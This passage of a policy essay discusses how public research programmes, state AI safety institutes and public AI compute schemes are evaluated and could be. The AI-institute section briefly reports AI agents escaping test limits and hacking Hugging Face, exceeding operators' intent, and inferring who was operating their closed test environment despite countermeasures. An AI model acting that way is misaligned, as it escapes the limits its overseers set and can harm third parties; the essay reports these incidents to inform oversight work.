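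The 2.3 per cent figure probably understates their result. In their model, each additional consortium multiplies a firm's claims by e^0.1547, or 1.167, a gain of about 17 per cent. They multiplied this gain by 0.14 to get 2.3 per cent. The 0.14 is probably the average number of past consortia per firm, which is low because most firms had joined none. If so, 2.3 per cent is the gain spread over all the firms, including those that gained nothing, and a firm that joined one more consortium gained about 17 per cent.

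Lechevalier and colleagues then tried to allow for firms that improve just before officials pick them. They predicted each firm's participation from its record three to five years earlier and used the prediction in place of actual participation. This works only if whatever attracted officials to the firm back then no longer affects its patents. They still found an effect of the consortia, but it disappeared when they used records from six to eight years earlier, which should be more likely to meet that condition. They suspected that the older records predicted participation too poorly to be useful. That is plausible, but the effect is less certain than the main result suggests.

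The timing of the consortia's effect also leaves its cause uncertain. The effect was clear only from about 1998, and the researchers credited the ministry, which had begun to plan its robot projects as a coherent strategy. Any other change that affected these firms in the late 1990s would look the same in the data. The first project under the new strategy, on humanoid robots, ran from 1998 to 2002. Critics called its goal too vague, and it produced no commercial results, so even if the strategy improved patents, it had not yet improved products.

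They also asked whether the state was needed, since firms can collaborate without it. Joint research that firms had arranged themselves was associated with better patents in the same year but had no lasting effect, whereas past government consortia had one. Several companies told the researchers that negotiating over who would own the results was troublesome, and one said it was easier when the government or a large firm took the lead. These findings make a reasonable case for the state as an organiser, although the lasting effect of past consortia also disappeared when the researchers looked only at firms that had been in government projects.

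### A European comparison

The economists Luigi Benfratello and Alessandro Sembenelli made a comparison of this kind in Europe in 2002, in *Research joint ventures and firm level performance*. They studied firms in collaborative projects under the third and fourth Framework Programmes, which included the later phases of ESPRIT, and under EUREKA, a separate European scheme. In EUREKA, firms propose their own projects, usually closer to commercial use, and national governments decide whether to help pay for them.

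Firms in EUREKA projects improved their labour productivity and profit margins, while firms in Framework Programme projects did no better than a control sample. This supports the reviewers who had complained since 1992 that ESPRIT's firms made too little use of the results, but the evidence is not conclusive. The figures cover all fields, not just computing. Firms with a product nearly ready would also tend to choose EUREKA, so selection could explain part of the difference. Early-stage research may need longer to affect profits than the few years the study covered.

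### What reviews of many evaluations can add

Cunningham and Gök's 2012 review of policies for collaborative research, which drew on many evaluations, found that establishing causes was a frequent problem in both the academic literature and the official evaluations. Without a counterfactual, or at least a benchmark from before the partners began to work together, it was difficult even to identify what a collaboration had produced.

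The same problem affects the lessons they drew. They concluded that a programme's success was closely tied to the characteristics of its participants, and recommended that programmes pair new partners with ones who had collaborated before. Selection bias would produce this finding, because experienced firms tend to do well in any programme. They also found that successful programmes had strong governance and audit. That may be because good management helps, or because promising programmes attract good managers. Their advice to keep bureaucracy to a minimum is probably sound, but not because of the statistics.

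### Waiting, and the charts that start from success

Defenders of the 1980s programmes often said that it was too soon to judge them. The best-known evidence for waiting is a chart that the US National Research Council first published in 1995 and has since redrawn several times. For each technology, parallel lines show university research, industry research and products, and the product line changes appearance when the market reaches a billion dollars a year. Readers nicknamed the chart "tire tracks" because of how it looks. It usually shows a decade or more between the first research and a large industry, with ideas and people moving in both directions between universities and companies.

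The charts are a good reason not to judge research by the sales it has produced after three years. An auditor who looked in 1975 for a return on early research into computer networks would have found almost none.

The council's charts are much weaker as evidence that a particular programme will succeed if people wait. The council started from successful industries and traced their origins, so its charts leave out research that did not lead to a successful industry, such as the general expert system that DARPA wanted in 1983. Suppose that 100 lines of research begin and 10 lead to large industries after 15 years. A chart of those 10 would show the delay correctly, but it would omit the 90 failures, so a reader could not tell from it that any given project would probably not produce a large industry even after 15 years.

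The charts also show only which work came first. Public research may have started ten years before the products and still made little difference, if companies would have done the same work a little later.

An evaluator can avoid the first fault by starting from a dated list of projects, good and bad, and tracking all of them over time, roughly as Japan does.

### Japan's follow-up system

The ministry that ran the Fifth Generation project became the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) in 2001. Under its evaluation guidelines of April 2025, METI surveys participants for several years after a project ends. It also chooses some projects for a full follow-up evaluation by outsiders, who are meant to find out whether the results reached society, and why or why not. These evaluators should in principle have no stake in the project, a stricter rule than the one that governed the 1993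 committee. They are also meant to check whether the end-of-project evaluation was right.

In March 2015, METI published a follow-up survey with answers from 164 organisations that had taken part in 55 finished projects. About 84 per cent said they had met or exceeded their technical targets, and only two called their project a failure. Yet two to six years after the final evaluations, 29 per cent had reached the stage of making or selling a product and 34 per cent had given up. The most common reason for giving up, mentioned by 43 per cent of those organisations, was a lack of people or money.

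How well an organisation met its targets has some value as an early sign of whether it will later give up. In survey results that METI published in July 2017, 6 per cent of the organisations that had exceeded their targets later gave up, compared with 26 per cent of those that had just met them and 38 per cent of those that had fallen somewhat short. However, the first group contained only 16 organisations.

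METI used the answers to advise future projects to consult likely users and change their plans accordingly. Of the organisations that had changed their plans after such discussions, 17 per cent (6 of 35) had reached the market, against 7 per cent (3 of 42) of those that had not. These numbers are small, but METI did find a statistically significant link between consulting users and reaching the market when it pooled two years of answers. That could still mean that organisations with a saleable idea are more likely to find users to talk to.

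METI's full follow-up evaluation published in 2017 covered the Information Grand Voyage project, which ran from 2007 to 2009, cost ¥11.3 billion and aimed to develop services that search and use very large amounts of data. The evaluators credited the project with foreseeing the importance of such data and drafting guidelines on personal information. They regretted that Japan had not used this early start to become a leader in the field. They also said they could not see how the ministry had applied the lessons to its later computing projects, although learning such lessons is the main purpose of the evaluation system.

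By February 2026 METI had enough surveys to see how projects develop over time. Using answers from up to 803 organisations, it concluded in its latest report that most progress towards a product comes within two years of the final evaluation. After that, the share of organisations with a product hardly grew, while the share that had given up kept rising steadily. After six years, nearly half had not reached the commercial stage.

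This does not fit easily with the call for patience. If most projects that succeed do so early, an evaluator learns little by waiting from the second year to the sixth, and the report proposed dropping the four-year survey. But METI mostly funds applied work, and six years is short compared with the time spans in the American charts. Of 22 organisations that gave a simple figure for when they expected their project to achieve its wider aims, 8 said ten years or more. The report proposed using such answers to decide when to hold a third survey.

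Evidence also disappears while evaluators wait. The 2026 report covered 132 organisations, but the ministry could reach only 79 of them because contacts had moved or retired and some project teams had dissolved. Seventy-five replied, which is 95 per cent of those it reached but only 57 per cent of the total. Teams whose projects failed were probably the most likely to dissolve, so the surveys may understate how many gave up. Memory is unreliable as well. In the 2015 survey, 20 of the 164 organisations gave the wrong answer when METI asked whether it had commissioned their research or subsidised it.

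One remedy is to make cooperation with later surveys a condition of funding. NEDO, the agency that manages much of Japan's state-funded industrial research, does this in its contracts and grant rules, according to its August 2026 guide for participants. It may also share the answers with universities and other researchers. METI's surveys record which projects led to products but leave out firms that got no support, whereas Branstetter and Sakakibara included such firms in their studies of consortia but could count only patents. Researchers with both kinds of data could examine whether supported firms bring more products to market than similar firms without support.

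The 2026 report also suggested full follow-up evaluations of projects that evaluators had praised for their technology at the end but that then failed to reach the market. This would probably teach officials more than starting with successes and tracing them back. The evaluations would still need to include some successful projects for comparison, since a weakness found in every failure may be just as common among the successes.

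### Newer work on large public research programmes

Since 2023 economists have produced stronger evidence on whether large public spending on research causes growth. They look for changes in spending that were unrelated to how well the firms or the economy were doing, which removes much of the selection problem.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the returns to federal research in the United States in *The Returns to Government R&D*, a 2023 paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. They examined the research budgets of five federal agencies since the Second World War, and used only changes made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. They estimated that non-military research had returned between 150 and 300 per cent, mostly after long delays. They found much weaker evidence of gains from defence research.

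This is a good argument for public research in general, but it cannot show whether Strategic Computing was worth a billion dollars. DARPA's money came from the defence budget, where the average return is least certain. Even if that average were high, many programmes could still have been worthless.

Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley came closer to judging one programme in *Moonshot*, published in the American Economic Review in 2025. They studied the American space race of the 1960s, which was mainly a response to the Soviet Union and not to the condition of American industry. They used declassified intelligence documents on Soviet space technology to identify places where American inventors had worked on similar things before the race began, and which were therefore already well placed to win contracts. Manufacturing in space-related industries grew faster in these places once NASA's money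 arrived. But the gains were about as large as economists usually find for other kinds of government spending, which suggests that the programme helped the economy mostly as any large public contract would have.

The evaluations of the 1980s programmes did not compare them with other spending, and that comparison would be hard to make now. NASA's budget was large enough to show up in the statistics of whole counties and industries. Alvey's £200 million of public money, spread over five years and hundreds of projects, was probably too small to stand out from everything else affecting British electronics firms. The 1980s programmes also chose their participants partly for their strength, and did not leave a group of nearly identical firms that had narrowly missed out. An economist could still compare the projects that ESPRIT accepted with those it narrowly rejected, if the Commission has kept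 the scores.

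## State AI safety institutes: how they are judged now and how they could be

A state AI safety institute is a government-funded body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. These institutes affect economic statistics far less than NASA did, because they spend little and their founders mostly want them to prevent certain accidents and attacks. Ministers and legislators have nevertheless formed opinions of them and voted to fund them on that basis.

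### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023. Its mission, according to its website, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. In *Artificial intelligence update*, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament that the institute is also meant to work with developers on making models more secure before release and to supply independent evidence for government policy.

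On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers told Parliament that AISI would take a leading role in testing models from any country. AI Now, a New York research institute critical of the AI industry, saw the new name and AISI's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory as a turn towards national security.

In its annual report, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) set aside £240 million for the institute over the four financial years to March 2030, an average of £60 million a year. This is slightly below the £66 million given on the institute's website. More than 100 technical staff work at the institute.

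Its place in government is less clear than its budget. The website lists it as part of DSIT. But in September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, addressed her letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026) to Narayan at the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. A different committee of MPs oversees that department.

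AISI has no legal right to see a model and relies on the goodwill of developers, most of them American. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Officials wanted to be sure that US systems were secure first, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model for testing. The administration withdrew the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

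### The American centre

President Joe Biden's Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 President Donald Trump's commerce secretary turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation, pro-science". By November 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

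It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*, *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026)

A request from members of Congress to those who set the budget puts the centre's funding within $55 million for all AI work at its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). No act of Congress established the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law, with $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and another change of name (Roll Call, 2026).

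The department hired a director for the centre in April 2026 and fired him within days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that this would let politicians alter or mute the centre's findings, while others thought it might bring the centre more prominence and money.

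Each name suggests a different test of success.

| Date | Name | What an evaluator might take it to promise |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI Safety Institute (Britain) | Less harm of any kind from advanced AI |
| February 2025 | AI Security Institute (Britain) | Fewer attacks, weapons and crimes that use AI |
| Until 2025 | US AI Safety Institute | Less harm of any kind from advanced AI |
| 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Standards that firms adopt, and faster progress |
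| By November 2026 | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | American progress towards the most powerful systems |
| Proposed in June 2026 | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Security and progress together |

A test result that delays a release is a success for a safety institute but might be a failure for a centre that promotes innovation. Britain's AISI changed its name more than its work, and it still studies how models influence people as well as how they help attackers. As with Strategic Computing, a fair evaluator would need a dated record of what ministers asked for at each stage.

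### The European alternative

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, works under the AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine a company that refuses access. It also requires the Commission to evaluate the office by August 2028, including whether it has enough powers and resources, and to report to the European Parliament and the Council.

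This closely resembles the arrangement for ESPRIT. The legal deadline means the review should happen even if nobody in office wants it, but the Commission will again organise the review of its own work.

### How officials and politicians judge them now

The AI Security Institute (AISI) listed activities in its early reports on its own work. Its *Fourth progress report*, from 2024, announced a new office in San Francisco, a Canadian partnership and a technical team of more than 30. In December 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*, by AISI's director (Beaumont, 2025), also counted results. It reported dozens of flaws found with OpenAI and Anthropic, and 62,000 found in an exercise on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This is an improvement, but the totals are so different that they almost certainly count different kinds of thing. The Commission's "major results" from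 ESPRIT had a similar problem.

DSIT's annual report is the closest thing to an official performance report on the institute. The department's most senior official wrote that AISI had tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the main developers. The report lists the £240 million under economic growth but the institute's achievements under "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that outcome is the share of adults who tell the communications regulator that they met potentially harmful content or behaviour online in the past four weeks. This share, which was 63 per cent in 2022 and 66 per cent in 2025, could stay the same whether AISI did its work well or badly.

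DSIT agreed a plan for 2025–26 with three intended outcomes but did not publish it. It replaced the outcomes in December 2025 after a change of minister.

Parliament has asked sharper questions, though mostly about the law. After OpenAI's agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, Onwurah asked in her letter how confident the government was in developers' own tests. In October, MPs on the business committee questioned four developers about their work with AISI, and then questioned AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), called AISI's work "invaluable" and identified ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of any power to demand models or stop a release. These gaps are in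 the legal framework and don't bear on how well AISI uses the access it has.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the most favourable outside verdict, calling AISI "highly effective". It cites the flaws AISI had found, the non-profits that use its software, the experts it had recruited and the ten other countries with similar bodies. Recruitment and imitation are evidence of AISI's reputation rather than its effectiveness, and Japan's Fifth Generation project was widely imitated too. The paper also recommends that AISI help British testing companies win business. If ministers agreed, evaluators would soon count the contracts those companies won as a measure of AISI's success.

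In November 2026 the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, endorsed AISI in a different way, by acting on its advice. Its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, briefed him on the growing risks in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The next day Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement.

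That is good evidence of influence, and better than a count of publications. But *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which Burnham also credited his conversations with company heads and other leaders, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of his agenda for the G20 group of large economies. Evidence of influence also doesn't show that the advice was correct. The same announcement mentioned another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but didn't give AISI's share or a target for it.

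In the United States, the most visible judge is Congress, which began asking in August 2026 why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Others have judged the centre mainly by its size. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said it could benefit from more resources (FedScoop, 2026), and OpenAI has lobbied for it to have more money and support. OpenAI may find the centre's tests useful, or it may prefer a friendly federal tester to a strict regulator.

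### What the general rules on evaluation require

Britain's main guidance on evaluating policy is the Treasury's Magenta Book. It distinguishes three kinds of evaluation: whether officials carried out a policy as intended (*process*), what difference it made (*impact*), and whether the benefits justified the cost (*value for money*). It tells departments to plan the evaluation while they design the policy, so that they collect baseline data in time, and to match the effort to the policy's cost and risk.

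The Magenta Book accepts *theory-based* evaluation when there is no comparison group. The evaluator writes down each step by which the policy is supposed to work, then looks for evidence of each step and for rival explanations. For AISI, the steps might be that a tester finds a flaw, the developer fixes it, the fix holds, and an attacker who would have used the flaw fails. This method suits a safety institute because the early steps leave records even if the last one does not. But the Magenta Book is guidance, so departments are not legally required to follow it.

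The Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018, known as the Evidence Act, applies to the large American departments, including Commerce. Each must appoint an evaluation officer, publish a plan every four years listing the questions it wants evidence on, and publish a yearly plan of its significant evaluations. The department largely decides which evaluations are significant. The AI centre's $10 million is about half of one per cent of NIST's $1.85 billion, so Commerce could comply fully with the law without ever evaluating the centre.

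### Why a quiet year proves little

American officials crash-test cars and publish the results, and enough real crashes happen every year to check whether the cars that did well in the tests also protect people on the road. An evaluator would like to check AI safety tests the same way, but catastrophes caused by AI are too rare.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a serious AI incident is 10 per cent a year without an institute and 5 per cent a year with an effective one. The probability of three years with no incident is then:

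0.90³ = 0.73 without an effective institute

0.95³ = 0.86 with one

If an effective institute cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 10 to 5 per cent, the probability of three years without one is 0.86 with an effective institute and 0.73 with an ineffective one. After three such years, an evaluator who began with even odds that the institute was effective should put the probability at only 0.86 / (0.86 + 0.73), or 54 per cent. Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056, so reaching odds of ten to one would take about 43 quiet years in all. An institute that halved the risk would be extremely good value, but evaluators would have to wait far too long for the incident record to show it.

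Comparing countries with and without institutes does not help much either, because both can benefit from an institute's work. When a developer fixes a flaw that British testers found, the fix protects users everywhere, including in countries that have no institute.

Near misses are more common than catastrophes and more useful for judging a safety institute. Narayan described several from the summer of 2026 in which agents went beyond what their operators intended, and thought existing security measures would almost certainly have prevented them. But the number of reported incidents depends on who reports them, and Britain has no compulsory reporting. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Attackers may have become more active, or victims may have become better at recognising AI, but neither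 would show that AISI had failed.

### Access, secrecy and speed

The companies that AISI tests also control most of the evidence about AISI's work. The American request kept new models from its testers for 17 days. If it had lasted a year, AISI would have tested fewer models without becoming any worse at testing. Companies can also affect what is published. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about its safety work. An institute that needs companies' permission to test their models has some reason to be tactful in what it publishes, and an evaluator who asks those companies whether the institute is useful is asking people who can withdraw that permission.

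Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to break a model's safeguards would help attackers. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) notes that AISI published aggregated results from its tests of more than 30 models. Readers can't use these results to check any single test. The National Audit Office, which examined Alvey in 1988, could check more because it has a legal right to see a department's papers, and it could publish a verdict without the technical details.

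The speed of AI development also makes the usual review cycle less useful. The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, AISI was reporting that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If the five-month rate continued, tasks would lengthen about 150-fold in three years, the gap between Alvey's end and its final evaluation. A review on that timetable would describe how well the institute had tested models no longer in use, though it could still show whether the institute had noticed the change early and adapted.

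### Five measures

Evaluators could use five measures that do not depend on catastrophes.

| Measure | Data needed | Counterfactual | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found and fixed before release | A dated log of each flaw, its severity, the fix and a retest | What the developer's own testers would have found | Splitting one flaw into many, or reporting trivial ones |
| Release decisions changed | The release plan before the test and after it | What the company would have done on its own evidence | A company drafts a reckless plan so that it can give way |
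| Results that other testers reproduce | Full methods, settings and computing budget | What testers would have concluded from the developer's results alone | Choosing easy tests, or partners who use the same software |
| Forecasts checked later | Predictions with dates and probabilities | A simple continuation of the past trend | Predicting only what is nearly certain |
| Lasting changes in developers' practice | Developers' procedures before the work and some years after | Similar procedures in areas the institute did not test | Adopting a procedure on paper |

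Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is strong at hacking, to a handful of partners. The AI Security Institute reports that it tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately weak system and find a hidden piece of text. It also ran simulated attacks that require many steps in sequence. The institute found continued improvement on the challenges and significant improvement on the longer attacks.

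This test may score nothing on the first measure, because it examined what the model could do and did not look for holes in its safeguards. But it is valuable for a government to learn early that models can carry out longer attacks. A target for the number of flaws found would push AISI away from such work.

Where testers do look for flaws, they could estimate their own additionality cheaply. The developer's team and the institute's team each hand a sealed list to a third party before they see the other's. Suppose, in an invented case, that the developer finds 60 flaws, the institute finds 40, and 24 are on both lists. The institute has then added 16 that the developer had missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist in total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

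60 × 40 / 24 = 100

The two teams have found 76 different flaws between them, so about 24 remain. The method assumes that both teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both will find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate of the total too low. The developer might also have found some of the 16 later. Even so, this comparison would be much better evidence than a count of flaws alone.

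Changes to companies' release decisions are the most tempting measure of an institute's effect, but probably the hardest to attribute. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) links AISI's findings to companies' decisions about deployment. But Anthropic had also tested Mythos, so it had its own reasons for restricting the model. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), repeating a CNBC report, says OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 after a request from the administration. An evaluator who saw only that a release had changed after a test could credit the wrong cause. The measure would also count false alarms as successes unless someone later checked whether the delay was justified.

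Reproducing results is a test of their quality, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) has some experience of it. Its archive lists a test of OpenAI's o1 model before release, in December 2024, and a joint exercise with testers from other countries in July 2025. But several national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, so a second team could repeat the first team's mistake. Results also depend on how much computing the testers use. AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's hacking ability, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). If an institute with a smaller budget repeated the Mythos tests and got lower scores, both sets of results could be correct, so institutes should report the budget with each result.

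Anyone can check a forecast without permission. AISI's estimate of an eight-month doubling time described past progress, but readers could easily have used it as a forecast. At that rate, tasks become 2.8 times as long in a year, compared with 5.3 times under the later five-month estimate. Narayan added that the most recent models had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. By contrast, the directors wrote to Burnham that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". That may be sound advice, but it gives no date or probability, so no later event could show it to be wrong.

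Evaluators can score a forecast that includes a probability by subtracting 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, then squaring the result. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80 per cent to something that happened scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 every time. Comparing AISI's average score with that of a simple trend line on the same questions would show whether its privileged access to models improves its judgement. An outsider should choose the questions, because the institute could choose easy ones.

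The last measure, lasting change in practice, is the same as behavioural additionality. After the Mythos test, an evaluator might ask whether Anthropic began running longer simulated attacks on its own models, and whether it was still doing so three years later. Companies improve their testing anyway as models become more capable, so a better approach is to compare, within one company, the risks AISI tested with similar risks it did not. The number of organisations that use Inspect is a weaker sign, because an organisation can install software and ignore the results.

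Of the five, the sealed lists and the scored forecasts should come first, because both produce a comparison and AISI could start both within months.

An evaluator should also count the institute's own failures. In April 2026 its researchers reported that an AI agent in one of their closed test environments had worked out which organisation it was in and who was probably operating it, despite their countermeasures. That summer AISI had its own incident with an agent that had internet access by design. It stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and is now tightening its controls. Its response was creditable and more open than the American centre's recent silence. But AISI investigated itself, and an outside evaluator would want to know what it had changed between April and the summer.

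### Objections

Evaluators can start collecting evidence on the institutes, although it is too early to judge their impact. The British one is three years old, and the American one has hardly had a settled year. Alvey's evaluators got their baseline by starting in the programme's first year, and it is already too late for AISI to do this for 2023. Governments are making funding decisions now, as the £240 million and the American bill show. They will use whatever evidence exists, which at present is mostly the number of models tested and staff hired.

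Evaluation also involves paperwork that takes scarce experts away from testing models, and AISI competes for those experts with companies that pay far more. One per cent of its budget would be about £600,000 a year, enough for a small outside team that works mainly from logs the testers ought to keep anyway. One per cent of the American centre's budget is $100,000, which would barely pay for one specialist, so evaluation would be a real burden there. The sensible solution is probably a joint review by several national institutes, led by an auditor so that the institutes don't simply praise each other.

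Finding independent people would be harder than finding the money. AISI recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and many of the experts who understand its testing have worked for the institute or the companies whose models it tests. Onwurah also asked in her letter how Matt Clifford could remain chair of ARIA, a public research agency, while taking a senior role at Anthropic. Japan's ministry faced the same shortage when it chose evaluators in 1991 and settled for collaborators. A panel could include a few insiders to explain the technology, but people with no stake in AI testing, such as specialists in aviation accidents or medicines regulation, should write the evaluation.

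The strongest objection is that evaluation rewards what people can count. AISI's most useful act of 2026 may have been a letter, which no target would have produced. If its managers had to show more flaws found each year, they would look for easy flaws. But leaving the institute without measures does not avoid this problem, since DSIT already reports the number of models the institute has tested. It would be better for the outsiders to pick a few tests at random each year and trace each one from the first finding to what the developer finally did. Staff who don't know which tests will be picked have less to gain from making the totals look good.

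## Public computing power for AI: how it is judged now and how it could be

Public compute programmes give researchers, public bodies or small firms time on large computers for AI, usually for free. Their managers can count chips, hours and users exactly, so these programmes have many more figures than the AI safety institutes do. Few of those figures show what the users would have done without the programme.

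### Three programmes

The American programme shares computers that others own. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft take part, according to GovExec (2026). Among federal agencies, DARPA, which ran Strategic Computing, supplies software tools and NASA supplies datasets, according to NSF. The pilot supported more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students. It was due to end in January 2026, but in September NSF set up an operations centre to turn it into a permanent service. The centre will coordinate the providers and train users. Granted's *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), an article on a commercial site, puts the award for the centre at $35 million over five years. NSF's stated aims are wider access to advanced AI research and American leadership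 in science and technology.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) opened in July 2025 and gives free computing time to researchers, public bodies, and small and medium-sized firms, according to DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026). Its two machines are Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge, and a third, Zenith, will add capacity in Cambridge. An archived government page, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, puts investment in the first two at about £350 million by 2030. In January 2026 DSIT (2026) promised more than £1 billion to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030. The government wants Britain to lead in AI and expects growth.

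The European Union has 19 "AI factories", centres linked to public supercomputers that offer computing time to researchers and start-ups. The figure comes from the Commission's own progress report, as described in The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. The Commission now wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories", and the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), an EU body whose board includes the Commission and 37 states, opened bidding for them in July 2026.

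EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) require a gigafactory to have at least the equivalent of 75,000 H100 chips, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. JUPITER, the most powerful machine in the existing AI factories, has the equivalent of about 24,000. The plan is to raise €30 billion, including €20 billion from companies. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far and that the chips will still be American. A further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget. In November, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for one of the two lots to February 2027 because some national governments were slow to commit money, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

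The EU and the participating states will receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU's share is free for public bodies, companies' EU-funded research and innovation by smaller firms. The companies that build a gigafactory can sell the rest of the computing time. The regulation gives the programme research, industrial and political aims, including Europe's "competitiveness and sovereignty as an AI continent".

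### What sponsors and auditors examine

NSF's *FY 2026 Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025), a document required by US law, lists the NAIRR pilot as one of three programmes the agency intended to evaluate. NSF planned to examine a single subject area, such as human health, and to ask either what lessons the pilot offered for a full programme or what early results had come from the research and training it supported. Staff would use interviews, documents and descriptive statistics, drawing on project records, recordings of annual meetings and reports from user groups. Internet2, the university networking organisation, wrote one such document, the *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting Final Report* (2026), with NSF funding.

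This material comes almost entirely from people who received computing time or provided it, so it can't show what happened to applicants NSF turned away. In the same plan, NSF considered surveying rejected applicants to a different scheme, for undergraduate research, to measure unmet demand. It is unclear whether NSF finished the NAIRR evaluation. When it announced the operations centre, it said the pilot had "demonstrated both the demand for and the impact of a national approach". The applications do show demand for free computing time. Impact is harder to demonstrate, and NSF's plan did not include a comparison that could have done it.

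The British government does not appear to have published an evaluation of AIRR. Ministers usually answer questions about it with counts and rankings. In February 2026 Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, told Parliament of more than 350 projects and said that Isambard-AI was one of the world's ten leading public supercomputers and the fourth greenest. Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the rankings to the Lords six days later. In April Narayan was also asked for the capacity of the two machines at three dates. Such figures provide a baseline for judging a promised twentyfold expansion, but they cover only what the government has installed.

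The European programme faces the most outside scrutiny. In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, criticised the Commission's investment in AI for vague and outdated targets, according to Heise's *EU Court of Auditors*. The auditors also found poor monitoring of EU-funded projects, according to Agence Europe's *European Court of Auditors criticises Commission’s AI policy*. The Court plans to report in 2027 on whether spending on supercomputers, data centres and related technology is "effectively supporting the growth of the European AI industry", according to its *2026+ Work Programme*.

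That report will probably come too early for the auditors to judge the gigafactories' results, though they will be able to judge the AI factories and the design of the gigafactory scheme. EuroHPC JU expects to select the gigafactories in early 2027 and wants them running within 18 months (*EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call*, 2026). Britain's auditors were in a similar position with Alvey in 1988.

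Another of the court's 2027 reports will examine joint undertakings, such as EuroHPC JU, and whether other partners' contributions effectively add to the EU's money. The EU may pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, and participating states must at least match it. If each pays 17 per cent, companies cover the other 66 per cent, or nearly two euros for each public euro. This is also roughly the ratio in the €30 billion plan. The ratio follows from the funding rules and, as with ESPRIT's half shares, would be the same if the companies had already planned to build the data centres. It therefore doesn't show whether the public money helps to "unlock" the private investment, as EuroHPC JU says it does.

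The regulation requires each gigafactory to submit an audit report and data on the use of the EU's computing time by 31 January every year. The governing board must also compare each type of user's share of the time with demand, and correct serious imbalances. To do that properly, it will need records of the requests it refused as well as those it granted, and these records could help evaluators.

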